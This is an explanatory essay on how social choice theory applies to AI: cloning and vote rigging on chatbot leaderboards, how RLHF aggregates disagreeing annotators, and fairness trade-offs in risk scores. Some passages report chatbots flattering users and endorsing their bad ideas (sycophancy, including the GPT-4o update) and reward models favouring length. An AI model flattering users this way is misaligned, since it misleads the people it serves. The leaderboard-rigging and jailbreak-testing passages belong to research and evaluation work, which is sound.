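Hays and colleagues studied a simpler tactic, in which a company openly enters several copies of the same model. They assumed, in the arena's favour, that all voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model describes, with the same quality scores. With unlimited votes, there would be one correct ranking, and identical copies would tie. Any benefit from cloning under these assumptions therefore comes from the limited number of votes, not from a conflict between voters' preferences like the one in Arrow's theorem.

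A clone receives its own votes, which gives the company another chance to be lucky. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect. The clone also competes against every other model, and the results of those extra battles shift all the scores slightly, which may help or hurt the company.

The proof compares the disturbance caused by adding a competitor with the value of a second chance to win. The disturbance becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair. The second chance keeps its value as long as the original model has a real chance of coming first and the company has a real chance of winning nothing. Under those conditions, a company in a large enough arena always gains by entering another copy. The conditions exclude models that are hopeless or certain to win, because a second chance adds little for them.

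If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one company instead enters five copies of its model, it has 5 of the 14 entries, and its chance rises to about 36%.

To estimate the effect on real leaderboards, Hays and colleagues took Arena's scores from 1 January 2026, treated them as the models' true quality, and simulated votes. On the Expert, Multiturn and Coding leaderboards, a single clone raised some models by about eight places on average. These leaderboards had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and the models that gained most had many rivals with similar scores. Gains were much smaller on the Text leaderboard, which had more votes. Gains mostly disappeared for the very best models, partly because a model that never falls below third place can rise by two places at most.

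The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each company to rank its own models. If a model scores higher than one its maker ranked above it, the arena lowers its score to match. If the maker of the two Aya copies had ranked the luckier copy first in advance, the company's best score would have been 1069. If it had ranked the other copy first, both would have received 1052. Since the company cannot know which copy will be lucky, it does no better on average than with a single entry.

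In the simulations, this removed almost all the benefit of cloning. It also made the overall ranking more accurate, unless the companies' own rankings were very poor. But companies would not always have a reason to rank their models honestly. A company with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one might rank the open model first, so that an unlucky score for the closed model couldn't lower the open model's place on a leaderboard for open models. Hays and colleagues show that applying the correction to each leaderboard separately solves this problem. A company could still enter copies one after another, ranking each new copy above the earlier ones, until one got a high score by luck.

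### Rigged votes and narrow margins

Outsiders can also try to influence a leaderboard by voting dishonestly. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written in cooperation with the arena's developers, reports that an attacker could usually work out which model had written an answer. In simulations without strong defences, moving a leading model up or down typically took no more than a few thousand votes. The developers knew of no real attempt at the time. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes a more efficient attack that also uses battles in which the target model doesn't appear, since every vote can affect all the scores.

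Even if every vote is honest, the margin for first place may be very narrow. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) removed the most influential votes they could find and recalculated the scores. Removing 0.003% of the votes changed the leader on Chatbot Arena. This means the top two models were almost level, though removing the same number of votes at random might not have changed the leader.

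The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem has little to do with these attacks, because it concerns a voter with one ballot and the attacker casts hundreds or thousands. Even a simple majority vote between two options, where an honest ballot is always each voter's best choice, is vulnerable to someone who can vote a thousand times.

### What Arena has changed

Arena has since strengthened its defences against both rigged votes and lucky scores. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 it improved its filter for prompts that ask models to identify themselves and began giving less weight to models that appear in many battles. That September it started removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. If 2,000 lucky votes overstate a model's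 score by 20 points, adding 2,000 new ones should reduce the error to about 10.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also addresses the problem in the Llama 4 episode. A company that wants a score listed before its model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Companies may still test several variants privately and withdraw them. As of late October 2026, the changelog recorded no limit on clones and no requirement for companies to rank their own models.

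### Which theorem gave the warning?

Tideman's paper appeared 36 years before Chatbot Arena, and anyone who knew it had good reason to ask what would happen if a company entered two copies of a model. But his mechanism involves clones that every voter ranks next to each other, whereas identical models in an arena face different voters and get different results by luck. More votes would remove that luck, but a rule that is independent of clones would not. The Borda count's problem with clones, however, remains even with unlimited votes. I would therefore count Tideman's axiom as a useful warning about clones, but not as a prediction of this failure. Whether his original mechanism also affects arenas depends on how much their voters disagree, which also matters for training on human preferences.

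The theorem that does match the mechanism, by Hays and colleagues, came about a year after Singh and colleagues' experiment, which they cite as their starting point. The theorem could still prove predictive, because it implies that clones will help most where votes are few and scores are close. A single pair of Aya copies is not enough to test that.

A ranking can also be useful despite theoretical flaws. The closely related Elo system has known weaknesses in theory, but Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, found that it reliably reduced ranking errors on artificial data and on programs that play Atari games, though nobody was trying to game those rankings.

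There is little evidence of harm. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that investors were using arena scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment, so a misleading rank could be costly. The studies of cloning and private testing measured changes in scores and ranks, not losses to investors or customers. The clearest damage was to Meta's own reputation, which suffered because Meta entered a different model from the one it released. That practice is unrelated to cloning or tactical voting.

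## Do models trained on human preferences fail as social choice theory says they can?

The formula that ranks models on Arena also helps train them. Most chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns people's choices between answers into a score and trains the chatbot to increase it. When people disagree, the score has to favour some people over others, as an election result does. Researchers have therefore used social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to work out what can go wrong.

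### From many opinions to one score

In RLHF, annotators read pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer then fits a reward model to their choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the answers people tended to choose get higher scores. Finally, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the chatbot from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

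The reward model has no information about who made which choice. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as errors about a shared truth. This is reasonable when annotators are judging whether a program runs, but less so when they are judging whether a joke about religion is acceptable. Annotators often disagree. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, reported that OpenAI's annotators agreed about 73% of the time, although some of the disagreement was probably due to carelessness.

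The last step can turn a slight collective preference into near-certainty. In an idealised version, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours higher rewards. If β is 50 and one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 148.

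### Arrow, Sen and the chatbot

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies two impossibility theorems to this process. Arrow's theorem implies that no rule for combining annotators' rankings meets all of his conditions. The other theorem, by the economist Amartya Sen, shows that no rule can accept every set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and give at least two people each the final say over a private choice of their own.

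Sen's own example involves a prude, a libertine and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than see it go unread. If each man gets to decide whether he reads the book, "nobody" beats "the prude", and "the libertine" beats "nobody". But both men prefer "the prude" to "the libertine", so each of the three outcomes loses to another.

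Mishra translates this into two annotators and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that the matter is complicated. One annotator ranks them complicated, fascist, not fascist. The other ranks them not fascist, complicated, fascist. These rankings do not produce Sen's conflict. The second annotator ranks "not fascist" first, so the annotators do not unanimously prefer another answer to it, and a chatbot could give it without breaking either axiom. Other rankings would produce the conflict, so the slip does not affect the theorem.

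The paper's conclusion that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible" is harder to defend, because Sen's theorem assumes one outcome for everybody, but a chatbot can answer two users differently. Mishra recommends a similar approach, with separate models for particular groups, and also asks developers to publish the voting rules they use.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) conclude from Arrow's theorem that many reasonable rules remain once a developer gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives. The choice among those rules can still change the winner. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, and the Borda count puts C first, instant-runoff voting puts A first, and ranked pairs puts B first.

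### Why the reward follows the Borda count

Developers who use RLHF have already made this choice, often without knowing it. As in arenas, the Bradley-Terry ranking matches the Borda count if every pair is compared equally often. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer.

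The argument is short. Let p(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer answer y to answer z, and let r(y) be the score of y. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this share as σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). At the best fit, no small change to a score can reduce the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is zero. This gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of p(y, z)

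The right-hand side is how often y beats a randomly chosen rival, which is its Borda count on a different scale. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction on a small language model trained to name a favourite colour. The simulated population had the preferences of the earlier Borda example, with blue, red and green in place of A, B and C, so the majority preferred blue to red but red had the higher Borda count. After RLHF on 2,048 simulated comparisons, the model almost always answered red. When the researchers left green out, it answered blue. Including an option that nobody ranked first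 therefore changed the answer, which clearly violates independence, though the population was designed to produce such a violation.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues count the choice of red as a failure to respect the majority, but a defender of the Borda count could call it a good compromise, because red is nobody's last choice while blue is the last choice of two people in five. Halpern and colleagues note that the rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over divisive ones, and that critics think this rewards blandness.

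### What comparisons leave out

Pairwise choices also carry little information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% gain twenty. Including the information would benefit users by 3.2 units on average, but 80% of comparisons would favour leaving it out. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it collects. RLHF does get the ranking right if disagreement is the same kind of random noise for every answer, which may often be approximately true.

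In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how much benefit people can lose because of the missing information. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average benefit any policy could have achieved divided by the average benefit the trained model delivers, under the least favourable preferences that fit the data. A distortion of 5 means that, in this worst case, people get on average a fifth of the benefit that was possible.

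The bounds depend on a number η, which is larger when annotators more reliably choose the answer they value more. For large η, any method that collects one comparison per annotator has a worst-case distortion of at least about η/2. For RLHF without the penalty on drifting, the worst case is at least about η and at most of order η². The worst case grows with reliability because occasional mistakes between nearly equal answers show, over many choices, that the answers are close in value. Without such mistakes, the choices show only which answer people prefer. The distortion in real populations may be far lower than in the worst case.

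One method, the maximal lottery, reaches the lower bound of η/2. It assigns each answer a probability, chosen so that an answer drawn from it wins at least as often as it loses against an answer drawn from any other lottery. If one answer beats every rival by majority vote, it gets all the probability. In Condorcet's three-way cycle, each answer gets a third. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a copy of their model with an algorithm that approximates this rule. The copy answered blue whether or not green was in the list. When preferences formed a cycle, it named each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on a single arbitrary colour.

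A maximal lottery avoids Arrow's conflict by making the collective choice random. That seems harmless for favourite colours, but less so for questions that a company wants its chatbot to answer consistently. The lottery also never picks a minority's favourite when there is a majority winner. If three people in five like blue best and the other two like it least, all five would hear "blue" every time.

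### Clones in the training data

In arenas, identical models gained mainly from luck. In preference training, near-copies of an answer can change which answer ranks highest, as Tideman's original paper described for elections, because annotators disagree and the fitted reward follows the Borda count. Near-copies are easy to produce, since a chatbot asked the same question many times tends to give the same few answers in different words.

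Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding a near-copy of one answer can substantially change the rewards that the standard fitting method gives to other answers. To illustrate this, they had a language model write descriptions of Paris and simulate three kinds of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies to the data moved the highest average reward from descriptions focused on romance to those focused on art.

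Their remedy weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Two near-copies then share roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. With these weights, the average rewards in the Paris test hardly changed. The developer has to choose how to measure similarity between answers. Maximal lotteries are a less complete remedy. Halpern and colleagues report that exact copies do not affect them, but adding a near-copy still can. Procaccia and colleagues state that their test does not measure how common the problem is in practice.

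### Overruling everybody

The Borda count at least satisfies Pareto optimality, as every standard voting rule does. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that a fitted reward model can violate even this axiom by scoring B above A when every voter prefers A to B.

The difference arises because reward models have to score answers that no annotator has read. They therefore compute each score from the answer's features, using the same weights for all answers, instead of fitting a separate score for each answer. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. They assumed that each voter's preferences also fit some linear model. Even so, with Bradley-Terry and a broad family of similar methods, the best-fitting weights can reverse a unanimous preference.

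Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a smaller example that makes the cause easier to see. It has one voter, three answers with two features each, and two adjustable quantities, ε and δ. The voter's weights are (ε, 1), and answer c has the features (−δ, δ). With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the values are:

| Answer | Features | Value to the voter | Fitted reward |
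|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.094 |

The voter prefers a to c and c to b, but the fitted model puts c last.

To find the fitted rewards, call the model's weights θ₁ and θ₂, and require that θ₁² + θ₂² = 1, so that the model cannot simply make all its scores larger. Each comparison adds log(1 + e^(−m)) to the loss, where m is the margin by which the voter's choice outscores the alternative. The margins are:

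- θ₁ for a over b
- 1.1θ₁ − 0.1θ₂ for a over c
- 0.1(θ₂ − θ₁) for c over b

The model orders b and c correctly only if θ₂ is larger than θ₁. But the total loss reaches its minimum of 1.34 at about θ = (0.998, 0.055). The voter's own weights, scaled to the same length, have a loss of 1.68, and all weights that order the three answers correctly have a loss of at least 1.49.

Because the weights are limited, making one larger leaves less room for the others. Answer a is far from the other two, so a large θ₁ gives wide margins on both comparisons involving a. Answers b and c are close together, so ordering them correctly hardly reduces the loss. Without the limit, the model could satisfy all three comparisons by multiplying the voter's own weights by a large number. Disagreement among several voters has a similar effect to an explicit limit, because a wide margin on a disputed pair adds a large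 loss for the voters who prefer the other answer.

The problem can also occur with more flexible models. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and, given suitable limits on the parameters, for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Three voters are enough in both cases. For polynomials of degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The proof fixes the model first and then builds data on which it fails, so it does not show that any particular dataset causes a reversal. The two answers that the model ranks in the wrong order are also almost identical in these constructions, so the proof guarantees a violation but not a large one.

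The same paper shows how better data can help. With linear rewards and at least two differing voters, Pareto optimality holds if the differences between compared answers are spread evenly across all directions and have the same length. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, which is just enough to restore the correct order in the example above. Covering all directions evenly is harder, because language models typically describe text with hundreds or thousands of features. Under these ideal conditions, the fitted reward can still contradict a consistent majority, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether that is a fault, because a rule that always followed the majority would switch completely from one group's preferences to another's when support moved from 49% to 51%.

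Ge and colleagues instead designed a voting rule for linear rewards that never reverses a unanimous preference. They describe their results as theoretical and did not aim to outperform existing training methods.

Hundreds of annotators rarely agree unanimously, which limits the theorem's practical importance. Unanimity is more plausible when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, where a language model compares answers according to such principles. A reversal would then give the higher reward to the less helpful, less honest and more harmful of two answers.

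### Evidence from real preference data

The best evidence from real human choices comes from an experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues. They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had picked the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the less harmful answer in the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each prompt was paired with one safe answer and one harmful one.

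| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of the pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the Borda count, which can let an answer's great helpfulness make up for its harm. The experiment does not isolate that cause, since almost any single score fitted to both sets of labels would probably fall between the two extremes.

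Changing the method of aggregation reduced the problem. The researchers trained a model to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer, then judged answers by the bottom of the range, which is low when the two aims conflict. The rate fell to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only slightly, to 66.2%. This suggests that combining conflicting labels into one score was part of the cause. But the researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on them to see how it behaved.

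None of these studies measured how often a commercial reward model reverses a unanimous preference or changes its ranking because of near-copies. This would be hard to measure because several people would have to judge the same pair of answers, and in practice a newly generated answer may appear in only one comparison. Even a confirmed reversal might be an ordinary mistake on an unfamiliar answer rather than an effect of the mechanism in the proof.

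### Flattery and long answers

The best-documented failures of preference training look rather different from those social choice theory describes. One is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five leading chatbots and looked for its source in the training data. Annotators were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views, and both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

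A better way of combining annotators' preferences would not fix sycophancy, because the problem lies in the preferences themselves. If every annotator prefers the flattering answer, Pareto optimality requires the reward model to rank it higher, so a method that satisfies the axiom would still favor sycophancy.

In the most prominent case, OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers felt its behaviour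 was slightly off.

Aggregation played a part here, because OpenAI was combining several signals and the balance between them changed. The episode resembles the experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness labels in that respect. But the theorems do not determine how much weight a thumbs-up should have, and OpenAI's account does not describe a cycle, a clone or a reversed unanimous preference. The failure is closer to a recorded harm than anything in the studies of axioms, because it reached the public and OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

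Length bias is a second well-known failure. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that much of the improvement in reward during RLHF came from longer answers, and that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the gains in quality ratings. The simplest explanation is that annotators often like longer answers and the reward model overweights a feature that is easy to detect. The geometry in Hollender and Kraiczy's example could make this worse. If compared answers differ mostly in length, length may dominate the fitted weights and override a smaller difference that everyone cares about. Developers could test whether such reversals disappear when the training pairs are balanced for length.

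Social choice theory is more useful for explaining why chatbots' answers lose variety. Halpern and colleagues describe research in which strong training concentrated a model's output on a few high-reward answers and amplified majority views. A single reward encourages this because it records only one ranking, and training then exaggerates small differences in reward. The colour experiment with cyclic preferences shows the same effect on a small scale. But the effect depends on the strength of the training as well as the voting rule, so developers can preserve some variety by optimising less aggressively.

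The timing suggests that the theorems did little to predict real failures. Researchers had described sycophancy and length bias by late 2023, before the proofs about unanimity and near-copies appeared, and those proofs do not explain either problem. The unanimity theorem did not start from a known failure either, and the failure it shows to be possible may or may not happen in practice.

### Are preferences the right starting point?

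Some philosophers and computer scientists object to basing AI alignment on preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that a preference is a poor summary of what someone values. People construct preferences from reasons, and a choice between two answers leaves those reasons out. Some values may also be impossible to compare on a single scale, in which case no reward function represents them faithfully. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those for a good general-purpose assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards.

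Sycophancy illustrates their case well. A user may enjoy flattery and still agree, on reflection, that an adviser should not flatter. Training on the user's choices captures the enjoyment, while a standard for advisers could capture that judgment.

But people will also disagree about the standards. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about Constitutional AI, where somebody has to combine different views into a list of principles and then settle conflicts between them. Negotiation may handle this better than a vote, because the participants can give reasons and change their minds. If they still disagree at the end, they need a decision rule, and Arrow's theorem applies to that rule if it has to combine their rankings of three or more proposals into a single ranking.

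## How large are the disparities that the fairness theorem forces?

The fairness theorem for risk scores applies whenever predictions are imperfect and two groups have the predicted outcome at different rates, which is true of almost every real use of a risk score. The conditions for a voting paradox are much rarer, because large electorates seldom produce the combination of rankings it requires. The fairness theorem makes some disparity between the groups unavoidable, so its practical importance depends on how large that disparity has to be.

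### Chouldechova's identity

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. Four rates describe how it performs on a group of applicants:

- The **base rate**, p, is the share of the group that would default.
- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of people who would repay that the classifier flags anyway.
- The **false negative rate** (FNR) is the share of people who would default that the classifier misses.
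- The **positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of flagged people who would default.

An applicant who would repay wants a low false positive rate, while a loan officer wants a flag to mean the same thing for every applicant, which requires equal positive predictive values across groups. Error-rate balance means that groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that an equation links the four rates. As a share of the whole group, correct flags amount to p(1 − FNR) and false alarms to (1 − p)FPR. The positive predictive value sets the ratio between them, because there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for every correct flag. So (1 − p)FPR equals p(1 − FNR) multiplied by that ratio, and dividing by 1 − p gives

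FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, they differ only in the first factor, p/(1 − p), which is the odds of the outcome. The ratio of their false positive rates must then equal the ratio of their odds, unless both rates are zero.

Consider two groups of 1,000 applicants with base rates of 50% and 40%. The classifier has a PPV of 65% and an FNR of 35% in both:

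| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 325 | 260 |
| Would repay | 500 | 600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 175 | 140 |
| False positive rate | 35% | 23.3% |

A ten-point difference in base rates has produced a gap of nearly twelve points in false positive rates. When outcomes are rarer, the gap is smaller in percentage points but can be larger as a ratio. With base rates of 10% and 5% and the same PPV and FNR, the false positive rates would be 3.9% and 1.8%. The gap would be only about two points, but people who would repay would be more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second.

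### The theorem for risk scores

Many systems give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions for such scores:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group with a score of, say, 30%, 30% have the outcome.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
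- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

Under the fairness theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the available information predicts every outcome perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The theorem holds for any way of assigning scores, including human judgment.

A short argument shows why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If people with the outcome score a on average and people without it score b, then

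p = pa + (1 − p)b

which rearranges to p(1 − a + b) = b. The two balance conditions make a and b the same in both groups. Two different values of p can satisfy the equation only if both b and 1 − a + b are zero. That means b = 0 and a = 1, so everyone with the outcome has a score of 100% and everyone else has a score of zero.

Both theorems followed a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, but the general conflict between definitions of fairness was already known. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces it to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers studying school and job tests found that their definitions were incompatible.

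Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If a score nearly meets all three conditions, base rates must be nearly equal or prediction must be nearly perfect. Relaxing the conditions by a tiny amount therefore doesn't avoid the impossibility, but a bank can't determine from this result whether a tolerance of five points is tiny or generous.

### Allowing a difference of five points

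Suppose the bank in the loan example accepts five-point differences between the groups in both PPV and FNR. If group A has a PPV of 67.5% and an FNR of 37.5%, and group B has 62.5% and 32.5%, Chouldechova's identity gives false positive rates of 30.1% for A and 27% for B. The gap in false positive rates falls from nearly twelve points to about three. Differences of just under seven points in both PPV and FNR would close it.

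The theorem is less harmless than this suggests, because the three rates leave out the people whom the classifier does not flag. In the original example, 175 of the 500 unflagged people in group A would default (35%), compared with 140 of 600 in group B (23.3%). The adjustment removes most of the gap in false positive rates, but the default rates among unflagged people, now 34.9% and 22.9%, still differ by about twelve points.

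### A fixed total

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why an improvement on one measure can leave so much disparity elsewhere. They assume that a score is globally calibrated, meaning that 30% of all the people with a score of 30% have the outcome, though the share may differ between groups. They then measure two kinds of disparity:

- **Imbalance** is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome.
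- **Miscalibration** is the difference between the groups' rates of the outcome among people with the same score.

Each difference gets a weight, which is larger where there are more people and where both groups are well represented. If a fraction w of the population has a given outcome or score, and group A makes up a fraction s of those people, the weight is w × s(1 − s). The identity is

weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × (A's share of people with the outcome − A's share of people without it)

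The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. If every disparity is zero, the budget must be zero too, which requires either a perfect score or equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem is therefore a special case.

In the loan example, group A makes up 500 of the 900 people who would default (55.6%) and 500 of the 1,100 who would repay (45.5%), a difference of about 0.101. With a mean squared error of 0.21, the budget is 0.101 × 0.21, or about 0.021. If the score is calibrated within both groups, the whole budget goes to imbalance. Because the weights on the two imbalances add up to only about 0.25, people in group A then score 8.6 points higher on average than people in group B with the same outcome. Halving the mean squared error would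 halve this gap.

At the opposite extreme, if the bank gives everyone a score of 45%, the overall default rate, people with the same outcome always get the same score, so there is no imbalance. But 50% of group A and 40% of group B would default, so the score is five points too low for group A and five points too high for group B. The squared error is larger, at about 0.25, and all of the disparity is miscalibration.

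The bank's yes-or-no classifier also fits the identity if a flag counts as a score of 65% and no flag as about 29%. Its squared error is about 0.21 both before and after the five-point adjustment, so the budget stays the same. The adjustment reduced one disparity by creating others. It also made the classifier miss more defaulters in group A while still wrongly flagging more of that group's reliable borrowers. These two differences have opposite signs and nearly cancel in the identity, although neither makes up for the other for the people affected. The total can therefore be small even when there are large disparities in opposite directions.

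Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on four standard datasets, covering criminal defendants, incomes, German credit applicants and a bank's marketing campaign. They trained four types of model on each dataset and gradually gave the models more information. As the predictions improved, the total disparity fell almost exactly as the identity implied. They then tried fairness methods from two widely used software toolkits. Methods that reduced either imbalance or miscalibration tended to increase the other, and they also tended to make predictions less accurate, which increased the total. For a globally calibrated score, more accurate predictions are the only way to shrink the total disparity without changing the groups.

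### Fair selections in real datasets

Other researchers have asked how often real data would permit approximate fairness on several measures at once. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, began with the false positive rate, the false negative rate and overall accuracy. If base rates differ by ε and each measure may differ by up to γ, the share of all possible error rates that satisfy the limits is

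4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε²

With a five-point tolerance, this is 75% when the base rates differ by 20 points and 100% when they differ by ten. But accuracy is an easy third condition to meet. If two groups have the same false positive rate (FPR) and the same false negative rate (FNR), their accuracies differ only by ε × (FPR − FNR). That is two points when the base rates are ten points apart and the FPR and FNR are 20 points apart.

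Positive predictive value is more demanding, and Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for it, so they used a computer to count the possible combinations of rates on a grid of whole percentages. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. These combinations are arithmetically possible, but a developer may not be able to train a model that achieves any of them.

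A more realistic test used five datasets with 16 prediction tasks, including exam results in Ukraine, loan defaults in Taiwan and diabetes in Bangladesh. Dividing people by sex, race, education or place of residence gave 32 cases. In each, a program searched for a list of people to flag that kept every group's FPR, FNR and PPV within 20% of a reference group's. To imitate an imperfect model, at least 30% of the people on the list had to be flagged wrongly. The list's overall PPV also had to be at least as high as it would be without the fairness limits.

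The program succeeded for lists of any length in 15 cases and for some lengths in another 14. It found no suitable list in the remaining three, which are the last three rows here:

| Task and groups | Base rates | List lengths that worked |
|---|---|---|
| US income, by sex | 35.8% and 47.1% | All |
| Diabetes, by sex | 44.8% and 90.1% | 5–10% of people |
| Ukrainian exam, by sex | 4.3% and 10.7% | None |
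| German exam, urban and rural | 8.6% and 27.0% | None |
| Loan default, by education | 10.5% to 25.4% | None |

Chouldechova's identity helps explain this pattern. The base rates for the Ukrainian exam differ by only 6.4 points, but the odds are 2.7 times as high for boys as for girls. Equal PPV and FNR would therefore make the boys' false positive rate 2.7 times the girls' rate, far outside the 20% limit. The income gap is larger in percentage points, but the odds ratio is only 1.6.

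The diabetes result is less reassuring than it looks. A list covering 5–10% of people can include only a small part of the 61.5% who have the disease, so the false negative rate is around 90% whoever is on the list. When rates are this high, a limit of 20% on the ratio between them allows very unequal treatment. For example, if a list includes 10% of men with diabetes and 2% of women with diabetes, the false negative rates are 90% and 98%. These rates are within 9% of each other, but a man with the disease is five times as likely to be on the list as a woman with it.

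A more basic limit of the experiment is that the program knew everyone's outcome in advance and could choose exactly which mistakes to make. Bell and colleagues point out that a function could always reproduce the chosen list by storing which people are on it. This proves that a fair selection exists, but a real model has to make its selection before it knows the outcomes, using information that may be better for some groups than for others.

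### Tests on new cases

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) had earlier tested models on cases whose outcomes were not used in training. Three of its four datasets came from work with public agencies. A Kansas county wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail, the city of San Jose wanted to find dangerous housing, and El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find 10,000 students likely to drop out. The fourth dataset contained public data on requests for classroom funding.

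They measured fairness by recall, the share of people with the outcome that a list includes, which equals 1 − FNR. Recall would have revealed the problem in the diabetes example, because recalls of 10% and 2% differ by a factor of five. It also suits programmes that offer help, where the most serious mistake is to miss someone who needs it.

The unadjusted models had large disparities. In the Kansas data, recall was 40–100% higher for white people than for Black people. The researchers then gave each group its own score threshold, chosen to equalise recall on one set of cases, and applied the thresholds to a later set. This made recall nearly equal across the two groups. In all four settings, the share of correct selections changed by less than one percentage point.

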